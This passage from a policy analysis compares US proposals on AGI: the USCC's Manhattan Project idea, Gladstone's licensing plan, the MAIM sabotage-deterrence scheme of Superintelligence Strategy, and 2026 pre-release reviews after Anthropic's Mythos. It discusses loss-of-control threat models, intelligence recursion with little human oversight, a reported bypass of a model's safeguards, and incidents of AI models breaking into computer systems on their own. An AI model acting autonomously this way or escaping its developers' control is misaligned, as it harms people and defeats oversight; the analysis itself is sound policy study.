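When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he would rather the US government have the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged the risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was not concerned about the government's light approach to regulation. He worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

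Kuiken compares two possible owners of AGI, while Tegmark objects that AGI would have no owner in any useful sense. An invented example shows why this difference matters. Suppose that at a careful pace the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of building AGI first, and whichever does so has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of it. A crash program raises the American chance of being first to 80 percent but lowers the chance of control to 70 percent, because it makes everyone hurry.

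| Outcome | Careful pace | Crash program |
|---|---|---|
| United States controls AGI | 45% | 56% |
| China controls AGI | 45% | 14% |
| Nobody controls AGI | 10% | 30% |

The crash program makes a Chinese victory much less likely but triples the risk of losing control. Suppose an American-controlled AGI is worth 1, a Chinese-controlled one 0, and an uncontrolled one −*L*. The crash program is then better only if 0.56 − 0.30*L* is greater than 0.45 − 0.10*L*, which means *L* must be less than 0.55. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone would set *L* far higher and reject the crash program. They might accept it if it had a smaller effect on the risk of losing control or a larger effect on who wins.

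Tegmark's view is more extreme than the example. If the chance of control is close to zero at any speed the race allows, it makes no difference who wins, and the only useful course is not to build AGI. Tool AI, his alternative, would still leave the United States exposed if China built AGI anyway, so it works best with an agreement that both countries could verify, which his statement does not propose. The commissioners offered no reason to think that control would be likely.

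### The proposal disappears from the public list

USCC made 28 recommendations in November 2025, and none of those it published calls for an AGI program. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the commission may have kept the idea there. In public, it called for a race in quantum technology instead, asking Congress to set a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant funding, new laboratories and a software institute. Breaking Defense put this proposal in its headline, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

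The commission's reasoning about quantum computing was almost the same as Kuiken's about AGI. It presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption and was probably hiding its most advanced work. It also warned that the first country to succeed could gain an irreversible advantage. The argument fits quantum computing better because engineers can test whether a computer breaks a particular kind of encryption, and the harm is easy to specify. By contrast, a system might both meet and fail the commission's definition of AGI.

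The 2024 tools did not depend on AGI, and in 2025 USCC recommended versions of them for different targets. It wanted federal agencies to make binding multiyear commitments to buy products made with biotechnology. It also wanted the government to use and expand its industrial mobilization powers, which include DX ratings, to fix weak points in manufacturing supply chains.

The commission's most detailed AI proposal in 2025 was to change export controls on advanced chips from a "sell" model to a "rent" model. Customers in China would no longer receive chips above a certain level of performance, but could use some of them through the cloud under license rules. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report suspected military use or espionage. NSCAI had concentrated on chipmaking equipment, so the proposal shifts the target of export controls. It would make sense for any valuable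 AI, whether or not it is general.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), dated November 18, has a chapter on data and another on what the commission calls the AI stack, which runs from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. The summary may have left out a renewed call for one, but that would be surprising because it was the commission's most famous recommendation.

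Among the AI proposals in its summary, the commission wanted independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. Like the DX rating, this proposal addresses scarce manufacturing capacity, but it does so by restricting sales to Chinese customers instead of giving a government project priority.

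Kuiken's priority had changed by August 2026. That month, he said a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that draws on a Reuters report. The commission worried that American companies had used nearly all the training data on the open internet while China was collecting data from factories and other workplaces. NSCAI had also treated data as a national resource.

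USCC's *Two Loops*, a working paper from March 2026, undermines the argument for racing to AGI more directly. It describes a Chinese strategy of spreading open models through factories, logistics and robotics and learning from the data this produces. American companies might find the resulting advantages hard to copy even if their models stayed ahead on benchmarks. If that is right, the United States could build the most capable AI first and still lose the wider competition.

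New leadership does not explain the change, because Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program in February 2025, were the commission's chair and vice chair when it published the 2026 report. The commission's topics vary each year, which explains some of it, but the commission often repeats advice it cares about. It returned to investment screening in 2017, 2023 and 2025, and to undersea cables and Chinese drug ingredients in both 2025 and 2026. Inaction by Congress would not be a reason to give up on a recommendation either, since Congress often ignores them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

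The more likely explanation is that AGI never became a large part of the commission's thinking. One commissioner proposed the program and all 12 approved the report containing it, but the public report had little analysis of AGI for the commission to build on the following year. The commission still believed that the first country to master a technology might keep its advantage, and it applied that belief to quantum computing as readily as it had to AGI.

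## Two plans that start from dangerous AI: Gladstone and Superintelligence Strategy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wanted the government to acquire AGI but proposed no way to keep it under control. Two other plans from the same period start from the premise that AI is dangerous. Gladstone AI's action plan, published eight months before the commission's report, proposes that the government regulate AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published four months after the commission's report, proposes that the United States and its rivals restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

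### The evidence for Gladstone's warning

In November 2022, the State Department asked Gladstone, a four-person firm, for a report on AI risks, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. VentureBeat reports that the work began in October. Either way, the department's interest predates the boom that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November.

The finished plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), warned of risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, including human extinction. The State Department paid for the plan but did not endorse it, and a notice on the first page states that the authors are responsible for the contents.

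In the Gladstone report, Harris and colleagues described the dangers of losing control of AI and of its weaponization, for example by a foreign government that steals a powerful system from its American developer. They thought competition among the leading AI companies was driving both dangers by pushing the companies to put capabilities ahead of safety and security. The USCC, by contrast, treated a race as the reason to go faster.

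Gladstone defined AGI as a system that can outperform people in all economically and strategically relevant domains, such as making long-term plans that would work in the real world. It did not forecast when AGI would arrive, but it reported that the leading companies intended or expected to build it by the end of the decade or sooner.

Gladstone spent 13 months on the report and spoke with more than 200 people from three governments, cloud providers, AI safety groups and AI companies, some of them informally. The executive summary cites 14 sources. Six come from AI companies or their executives, five are news articles, two are Gladstone's own earlier studies, and one is an academic paper. This is good evidence that the companies were trying to build AGI and that some of their leaders feared it, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Executives have a commercial reason to describe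 their products as world-changing, although a warning that invites regulation also works against their interests.

### Sixteen actions in five lines of effort

The plan has five "lines of effort" containing 16 actions. The table sorts them by whether the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) or RAND's 2019 study had recommended something similar.

| Line of effort | Actions with an earlier counterpart | New actions |
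|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards from the executive branch, for one to three years | An observatory to follow advanced AI; controls on the AI supply chain | Mandatory safeguards for developers; a task force to oversee them |
| Preparedness | Interagency working groups; training for officials | A warning system for AI incidents; contingency plans |
| Research and standards | Funding for safety research; safety and security standards | None |
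| Permanent law, for the period after four years | None | A licensing agency; criminal and civil liability |
| International rules | Consensus with other countries on the risks; supply chain controls with allies | Safeguards in international law; an agency to verify them |

Eight of the 16 items (50 percent) have a precedent if retargeted items count, which is the lenient share. The strict share is 1 of 16 (6 percent), because only the research funding is close enough to count as carried over. Treating the task force as another version of NSCAI's White House council would raise the lenient share to 9 of 16 (56 percent).

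The AGI memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) scored 60 percent by the lenient measure. That score makes the two documents look more alike than they are, because the count gives a working group the same weight as a licensing agency. Three of Gladstone's new actions (the interim safeguards, the agency and the liability rules) would put broad legal duties on AI developers. NSCAI's main recommendations did not.

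Alignment research is the only item carried over from NSCAI's published report, and also the one most closely tied to AGI. NSCAI had called for research on value alignment, and Harris and colleagues wanted the government to fund alignment research that would still work on AGI. Most of the other actions would make sense even if the only danger were attackers using AI. A government could license powerful models because terrorists might misuse them, even if it was certain that the models would never resist their operators.

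Gladstone omits much of NSCAI's agenda, such as faster purchasing and AI for intelligence analysts. The State Department had asked for a report on risks, so the omission is weak evidence of Gladstone's position on that agenda.

### The licensing agency and limits on computing

Under the plan, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules for advanced AI and license its development and deployment. Congress would also decide who, from chip suppliers to users, is responsible when AI causes harm, and define emergency powers for incidents that move too fast for ordinary procedures.

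Harris and colleagues used "breakout" time to decide how strict the rules should be. In nuclear policy, this is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they defined it as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best. Emergency planners would work out how much warning they need, and the regulator would set limits that guarantee it. In their example, the limits would make training an equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

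A regulator can convert a target breakout time into a limit on computing. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, to train it. A cluster of 2,000 would take half as long, so a regulator aiming for 18 months would stop unlicensed developers from using much more than 1,000 chips. If better methods later halved the computing the model requires, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 530 chips to keep the breakout time at 18 months.

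Harris and colleagues expected regulators to keep updating the limits for this reason. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Tech Policy Press, a site on technology policy, pointed out in 2026 that regulators can measure it before training begins, but developers can stay just under a threshold or make a model more capable after training with little extra computing. The site recommended using computing power only as a first screen, along with tests for dangerous capabilities.

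Breakout time also assumes that an attacker has to train a model. By 2026 anyone could download a Chinese open model more capable than GPT-4, so the breakout time for that level of ability was almost nothing. The plan had noted that open models make the technology especially prone to spread, but limiting training can't withdraw a model that is already public.

### The three parts of Superintelligence Strategy

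*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Superintelligence Strategy has three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from using AI to dominate the others, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness to strengthen the American economy and armed forces.

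| Part | Proposal | Closest earlier recommendation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Threats to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence | None | New |
| Deterrence | Talks with rivals about red lines and escalation | NSCAI's security dialogue with China | Retargeted |
| Deterrence | Inspections of data centers | None | New |
| Nonproliferation | Tracking and control of advanced AI chips | NSCAI's controls on chipmaking equipment | Retargeted |
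| Nonproliferation | Protection of model weights | NSCAI's protection of AI intellectual property | Retargeted |
| Nonproliferation | Safeguards against misuse of models | NSCAI's research on AI security | Retargeted |
| Competitiveness | Domestic chipmaking | The same | Carried over |
| Competitiveness | Wider military use of AI | The same | Carried over |

Superintelligence Strategy does not number its recommendations, so a percentage would depend on how a coder divided the text, but its three parts clearly differ in how much they assume about AI. The competitiveness part does not need to assume superintelligence, because dependence on factories in Taiwan was already a good reason to build chip plants in 2021. Nonproliferation requires only that AI be useful for making weapons or attacking computer networks. The threat of sabotage makes sense only if a rival's AI project could endanger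 a country's survival.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, made a similar distinction among three dangers of racing. The first two, that a country might lose the race or that the race might start a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, losing control of the future to AI systems, is new. NSCAI's 2021 advice dealt with the first two. *Superintelligence Strategy* covers all three and uses the third as an extra reason for rivals to intervene.

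### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and Khoja later explained the reasoning in five steps.

1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
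2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. A small lead could suddenly become a huge one through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. With so little human oversight, the developer might also lose control, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.
4. Rivals can disrupt such a project. It needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
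5. Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt it, and a state that expects this will not attempt to dominate them.

The possible attacks range from covert interference with training to missile strikes on data centers. A rival would start with the milder ones to give the other side a chance to back down. Superintelligence Strategy recommended that states discuss this escalation ladder in advance, clarify their red lines, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others might see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

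Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast and a piece of advice. The forecast is that states will behave this way anyway, and the advice is to make the resulting standoff more stable. A reader could accept the forecast and still prefer a different policy.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tested the forecast by reducing it to three claims about a case where the United States leads. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. He also gave a 60 percent chance that the United States, if attacked in this way, would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a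 25 percent chance that all of the claims hold.

The result depends heavily on his guesses. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Anywhere in this range, MAIM is too likely for military planners to ignore but not likely enough for a government to rely on for protection.

### Red lines that rivals can see

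Deterrence usually requires a line that the other side knows not to cross. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, the launch of a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks proposed intelligence recursion as the line for AI, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, considers that line too late and too vague. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond, and that a developer could automate its research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which foreign governments can observe more easily.

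Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can still deter rivals. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also argued that early, mild sabotage would show where a state draws the line.

The problem of gradual automation has become more serious since that exchange. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents were already crucial to AI engineering and that an early stage of self-reinforcing progress was arguably under way. A rival waiting for "fully automated" research would have to decide when a company's remaining human researchers no longer matter. MIRI's earlier line would avoid that judgment, but it would also restrict a great deal of useful AI.

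*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, a site that Hendrycks edits, argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the strategy assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors had suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI found this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one.

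Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unrestricted race, but it is less convincing against the alternatives that two RAND critics of MAIM later helped to develop: Karl Mueller's "rideout" strategy, written with Frelinger, and Michael Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint. Both rely partly on resilience, so they depend less on judging a rival's progress correctly.

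### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one after an attack. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games cited in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

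In an invented example, a state values winning the race at 100 and would lose its investment of 10 if sabotage ended the project. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, which is positive until *s* reaches about 91 percent. If successful sabotage also brought wider attacks that raised the loss to 500, that threshold would fall to about 17 percent.

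Weak sabotage can therefore deter only if it comes with a much larger punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warned that such a policy would be far more likely to escalate out of control. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state that stops its program voluntarily loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it might as well continue and take the risk.

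Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that a state might race anyway but argued that MAIM would still help, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also rejected the comparison with MAD, because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM is preemption, which does not require the victim to know who did it. They compared MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

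This removes some objections but strengthens another. A state that expects preemption has a reason to hide its project, and a hidden project would make its rivals most nervous. The reply is most convincing if sabotage only has to provide a few years for negotiation, which is the purpose Superintelligence Strategy gives for it.

Two parts of the strategy also conflict. Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models closely, while deterrence requires their projects to remain visible and vulnerable to other governments. Delaney noted that someone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. A company could perhaps keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to the Chinese state, but theft by China was one of the dangers that NSCAI and SCSP most wanted to prevent.

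Chip controls create a similar problem. If they leave China further behind, its leaders have more reason to fear American superintelligence and to attack. Controls that made sense when the aim was simply to stay ahead become riskier if China can destroy American data centers.

### What changed in Eric Schmidt's advice

As chair of NSCAI in 2021, Schmidt endorsed domestic chipmaking, export controls, military use of AI, and talks with China to prevent accidental escalation. All four reappear in some form in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025. The largest change is in what the United States should do with a lead. NSCAI wanted the country to be at least two generations ahead of China in chips and did not suggest that an American lead could be dangerous in itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke an attack, and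 it opposes an AGI Manhattan Project like the one the USCC had proposed.

Schmidt's advice did not move steadily in that direction. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with fellow former NSCAI commissioner Jason Matheny and two others, called for a new defense agenda. It urged the United States and its partners to prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models, which goes well beyond checking the safety of companies' products. A month later SCSP, which Schmidt chaired, recommended Manhattan-style programs to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March.

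SCSP put no names on its memo, so Schmidt may not have agreed with all of it. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government could buy early access to powerful AI without trying to monopolize it. But in its companion memo on defense, SCSP told the United States to reach AGI first, and a Chinese official who read that would have had some reason to see it as the kind of bid for a monopoly that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against.

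Schmidt's co-authors could explain much of the difference. He was one of 15 commissioners in 2021 and one of three authors in 2025, and the lead author in 2025 runs an AI safety organization. AI had also improved enormously in those four years. It is impossible to tell from the signatures how much Schmidt changed his own mind, but he had led the main effort to speed up military AI and was now willing to endorse limits on how far ahead his country should try to get.

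### Licensing arrives without a licensing law

Gladstone's proposal for a licensing agency did not become law. But in 2026 the federal government began to influence when companies could release their most powerful models, without creating the agency or asking Congress for the authority.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the process started in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies could share information about software flaws, and a framework for the government to examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order describes both as voluntary and says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing,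 preclearance, or permitting requirement."

The denial reflected a legal limit as well as a preference. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out that the administration would need a new act of Congress or authority under an existing law to require permits lawfully, and that the order relied on neither.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing law to apply export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos. The directive concerned foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. The models became available again on July 1. NSCAI had wanted narrow export controls on the machines that make chips, whereas these controls applied to a finished American product that people were already using.

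OpenAI was more cautious. On June 26 it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The administration approved a wide release on July 8. It reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, a technology policy analyst, called the result a licensing system in practice in an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He returned to the subject in October for the legal site Lawfare. The framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

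Conner is a critic of the administration, but others used similar language. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, calls the action against Anthropic the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. The intelligence company Stratfor also referred to licensing in its title, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and warned that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

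The description fits the two best-documented cases. OpenAI waited for approval, having just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government considered dangerous. But an ordinary licensing system also has published standards, a duty to apply and a way to appeal. Outsiders can see no sign of these in a secret voluntary framework.

| | Gladstone's proposal | Practice in 2026 |
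|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new act of Congress | An executive order and existing export law |
| Standards | Rules from a regulator, with limits on computing as an example | An unpublished framework |
| Timing | Licenses for development and deployment | Review before release; in one case, export controls after it |
| Open models | A particular concern | Outside the framework |

Excluding open models leaves a large gap. As Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains, voluntary cooperation with developers was never likely to work with Chinese companies, which make some of the most advanced open models.

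The events of 2026 look more like the first stage of Gladstone's plan than its licensing agency. Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to impose safeguards and export controls on its own for one to three years, because they thought ordinary lawmaking would be too slow and this would gain time for a proper legal system. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treated the action against Anthropic as further evidence that such a system was missing.

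### Hacking, not AGI, was the immediate cause

By June 2026, the arguments about AGI had been public for more than two years, and the administration had spent much of that time opposing regulation. It changed course within two months of the Mythos announcement. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the order as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software. According to Transformer, the action against Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or the crossing of an agreed threshold.

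If Anthropic had built a program with the same hacking skills but no other abilities, the government would have had nearly the same reason to restrict it, so none of this required a belief in AGI. The reason for the restriction was closer to what Gladstone called weaponization than to loss of control.

AGI arguments may still have influenced the form of the response. The framework applies to highly capable general-purpose models, whereas a purely cyber policy could have covered all hacking tools. Gladstone and others had also made reviewing powerful models a familiar idea, so officials who suddenly needed a policy did not have to invent one. But no published evidence shows that they used Gladstone's plan, and pre-release testing is an obvious answer to a dangerous product.

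Politics is another possible cause. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the June action came from concern about safety or hostility to the company. The limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only cause, since the administration pressured OpenAI too.

Conner wanted Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He named two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. He argued for legislation partly because AI models had broken into computer systems on their own in several incidents. These incidents are small examples of the loss of control that Gladstone warned about, and they involved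 models that companies had already built.

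## Congress: the 2020 defense task force and the 2025 law on AGI planning

Gladstone wanted Congress to license AI developers, and Conner was still asking for legislation in 2026. In December 2025, Congress passed a provision that orders the Defense Department to form a committee of its own senior officials and plan for AGI, but it puts no duties on AI companies. In 2020, a panel of the House Armed Services Committee had advised the country on how to win an AI race. The panel's advice is hard to compare with the provision, because the panel could recommend anything its members agreed on, while the provision had to pass both chambers and be signed by the President.

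### The task force's Manhattan Project

Seth Moulton and Jim Banks chaired the Future of Defense Task Force (2020), which had four Democrats and four Republicans. The first of its 14 recommendations begins with "Using the Manhattan Project as a model" and calls for the United States to win the AI race by leading in the invention and use of AI. Four years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the same comparison for AGI. The task force's findings and recommendations do not mention AGI, although its members wanted a road map for the next 30 to 50 years.

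Under this ambitious heading, the members made three specific proposals:

- every major weapons program should evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it receives funding;
- all new major programs should be ready for AI and fit into the planned network linking the armed services;
- the Pentagon should have more authority to evaluate technology that is nearly ready for use.

If the Navy wanted a new ship for clearing mines, for example, the first rule would require it to consider an uncrewed boat before anyone paid for the ship. These purchasing rules include no central laboratory, crash budget or single goal, which are the usual reasons for invoking the Manhattan Project. The task force did propose large sums for science in general, with at least 1 percent of gross domestic product, or roughly $210 billion a year at the time, going to government-supported basic research.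 It also proposed a tenfold funding increase for offices that bring commercial technology into the armed forces.

The USCC's program therefore has the same slogan as the task force's first recommendation but a different policy tool and target, so the recommendation was not carried over. The beliefs behind the two proposals are much more alike. The task force expected whoever won the race in emerging technologies to have a military and economic advantage "for decades," possibly into the next century. In RAND's exercises, this kind of belief seemed to affect people's advice on AGI, and the members of Congress on the task force held it without referring to AGI.

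The task force also proposed a global AI treaty modeled on the Geneva Conventions, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Democracies would lead the drafting, every country developing AI would be invited to sign, and the parties could amend the text as technology changed. In its recommendations, the task force did not explain how the United States would persuade its rivals to sign while trying to beat them. The proposal is closer to Gladstone's international safeguards than to the Special Competitive Studies Project's (SCSP) AGI memo, which suggested only cooperation and norms.

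The task force also wanted an independent agency to set cybersecurity standards for defense contractors, inspect them regularly and fine those that fell short. This proposal covered a different group of companies, but it is a clearer precedent for the mandatory AGI cybersecurity standards that SCSP requested than the help that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) offered universities.

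### How the task force graded its own work

In March 2022 the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) reviewed progress on its 55 specific recommendations. It judged 14 (25 percent) fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 (62 percent) partly implemented or begun, and 7 (13 percent) stalled. The chairs, Moulton and Banks, signed the review, so they were assessing their own proposals. They adapted their scale from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's.

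| Grade | What it required |
|---|---|
| Full | A law, executive order or other action that fully codifies the recommendation |
| Near full | Most of it codified, with the rest on the way |
| Partial | Some of it codified, or codification on the way |
| Starting | A significant effort to begin codifying it |
| None | No effort, or significant barriers |

The grades measure whether officials wrote something down, which is easier to check than whether it worked. Some still look generous. The task force had asked the government to "bolster and expand" a Department of Homeland Security group on supply chain risks, and Moulton and Banks gave full marks because the department had extended the group by six months. They also gave full marks for cooperation between Cyber Command and the department's cybersecurity agency, though they noted that an inspector general had found that agreements between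 the two departments fell short.

None of the AI proposals received one of the top two grades. The requirement to consider an AI alternative counted as "starting" because Congress had asked for a report on autonomy in major weapons. The rule that new programs be ready for AI had made no progress, and the expanded authority to evaluate technology was partly in place. The treaty also counted as "starting," on weak evidence. The chairs cited the Pentagon's ethical guidelines, a European Union regulation that was still a proposal, and a nonbinding resolution from UNESCO, which the United States had left in 2018.

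The total of 55 also depends on how the chairs grouped the items. The 2020 report has 61 lettered items under its 14 recommendations. For the review, the chairs merged the four on the treaty into one, the three on outdated weapons into one, and the two on the law authorizing military force into one. The merging makes little difference to the overall result, but the whole treaty counts as one item, the same as encouraging civics lessons in public schools.

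### What Congress and the executive branch did with NSCAI's advice

Most successful federal AI legislation since the release of ChatGPT has passed as part of the annual defense bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Congress was already legislating on AI this way while NSCAI was at work. The defense law for fiscal year 2021 took effect two months before the commission's final report and included several ideas from its quarterly recommendations.

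One part of that law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2024). It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and a task force to plan shared computing for researchers. Other parts of the law authorized subsidies for chip factories but did not yet fund them, and required the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to report to the deputy secretary of defense.

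| NSCAI's recommendation | What followed | Position in January 2025, when SCSP's AGI memo appeared |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion for domestic chip manufacturing | CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives | Done |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment, with allies | US rules of October 2022; Japanese and Dutch controls in 2023 | Done, and extended to AI chips |
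| National infrastructure for AI research | Planning task force under the 2021 law; pilot from January 2024 | Partly done, with no permanent program in law |
| U.S. Digital Service Academy | No law to create it | Not done |
| Technology council under the Vice President | No such council | Not done |

The government did most on chip factories and export controls, and it went further than NSCAI on both. NSCAI had targeted the machines that make advanced chips, and the export rules of October 2022 also covered advanced AI chips themselves. The Commerce Department issued these rules almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release and justified them by citing China's military modernization and supercomputing. This major expansion of technology controls therefore came before the AGI reports and did not depend on their argument.

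The recommendations on staffing fared worst. SCSP was still asking for the academy in January 2025, and the Pentagon could not say exactly who its AI specialists were, nearly the same problem RAND had described in 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had recommended a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

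At least one change that Congress made, the AI office's direct line to the deputy secretary, did not last. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC, Project Maven and several other technology offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which also answered to the deputy secretary, according to an article from George Washington University. The department later moved the CDAO down into its research and engineering directorate. Some analysts warned that this would bury the AI effort, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, argued at Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it helped the office concentrate on delivering AI. A tally from 2022 would list the direct line as an accomplishment because it predates the move.

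### From an AGI committee to an AI futures committee

Senator Mike Rounds proposed a Pentagon committee on AGI in a July 2025 bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress put a revised version into section 1535 of the defense law for fiscal year 2026. The House passed that law by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The votes are weak evidence of support for AGI planning, because the law is 1,259 pages long and mostly unrelated to AI.

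Rounds's bill differs in several ways from the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies.

| | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
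| Subject of the adoption strategy | AGI | "Advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Guardrails in the strategy | Ethical and policy | Also technical, to keep appropriate human decisions and prevent misuse |
| Money | Possible purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad estimates of funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The financing ideas in Rounds's bill resemble SCSP's infrastructure bank for AGI, and its purchase commitments are close to the long contracts that the USCC wanted. Congress removed all of these provisions and added more on oversight. It also required a policy for evaluating and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI.

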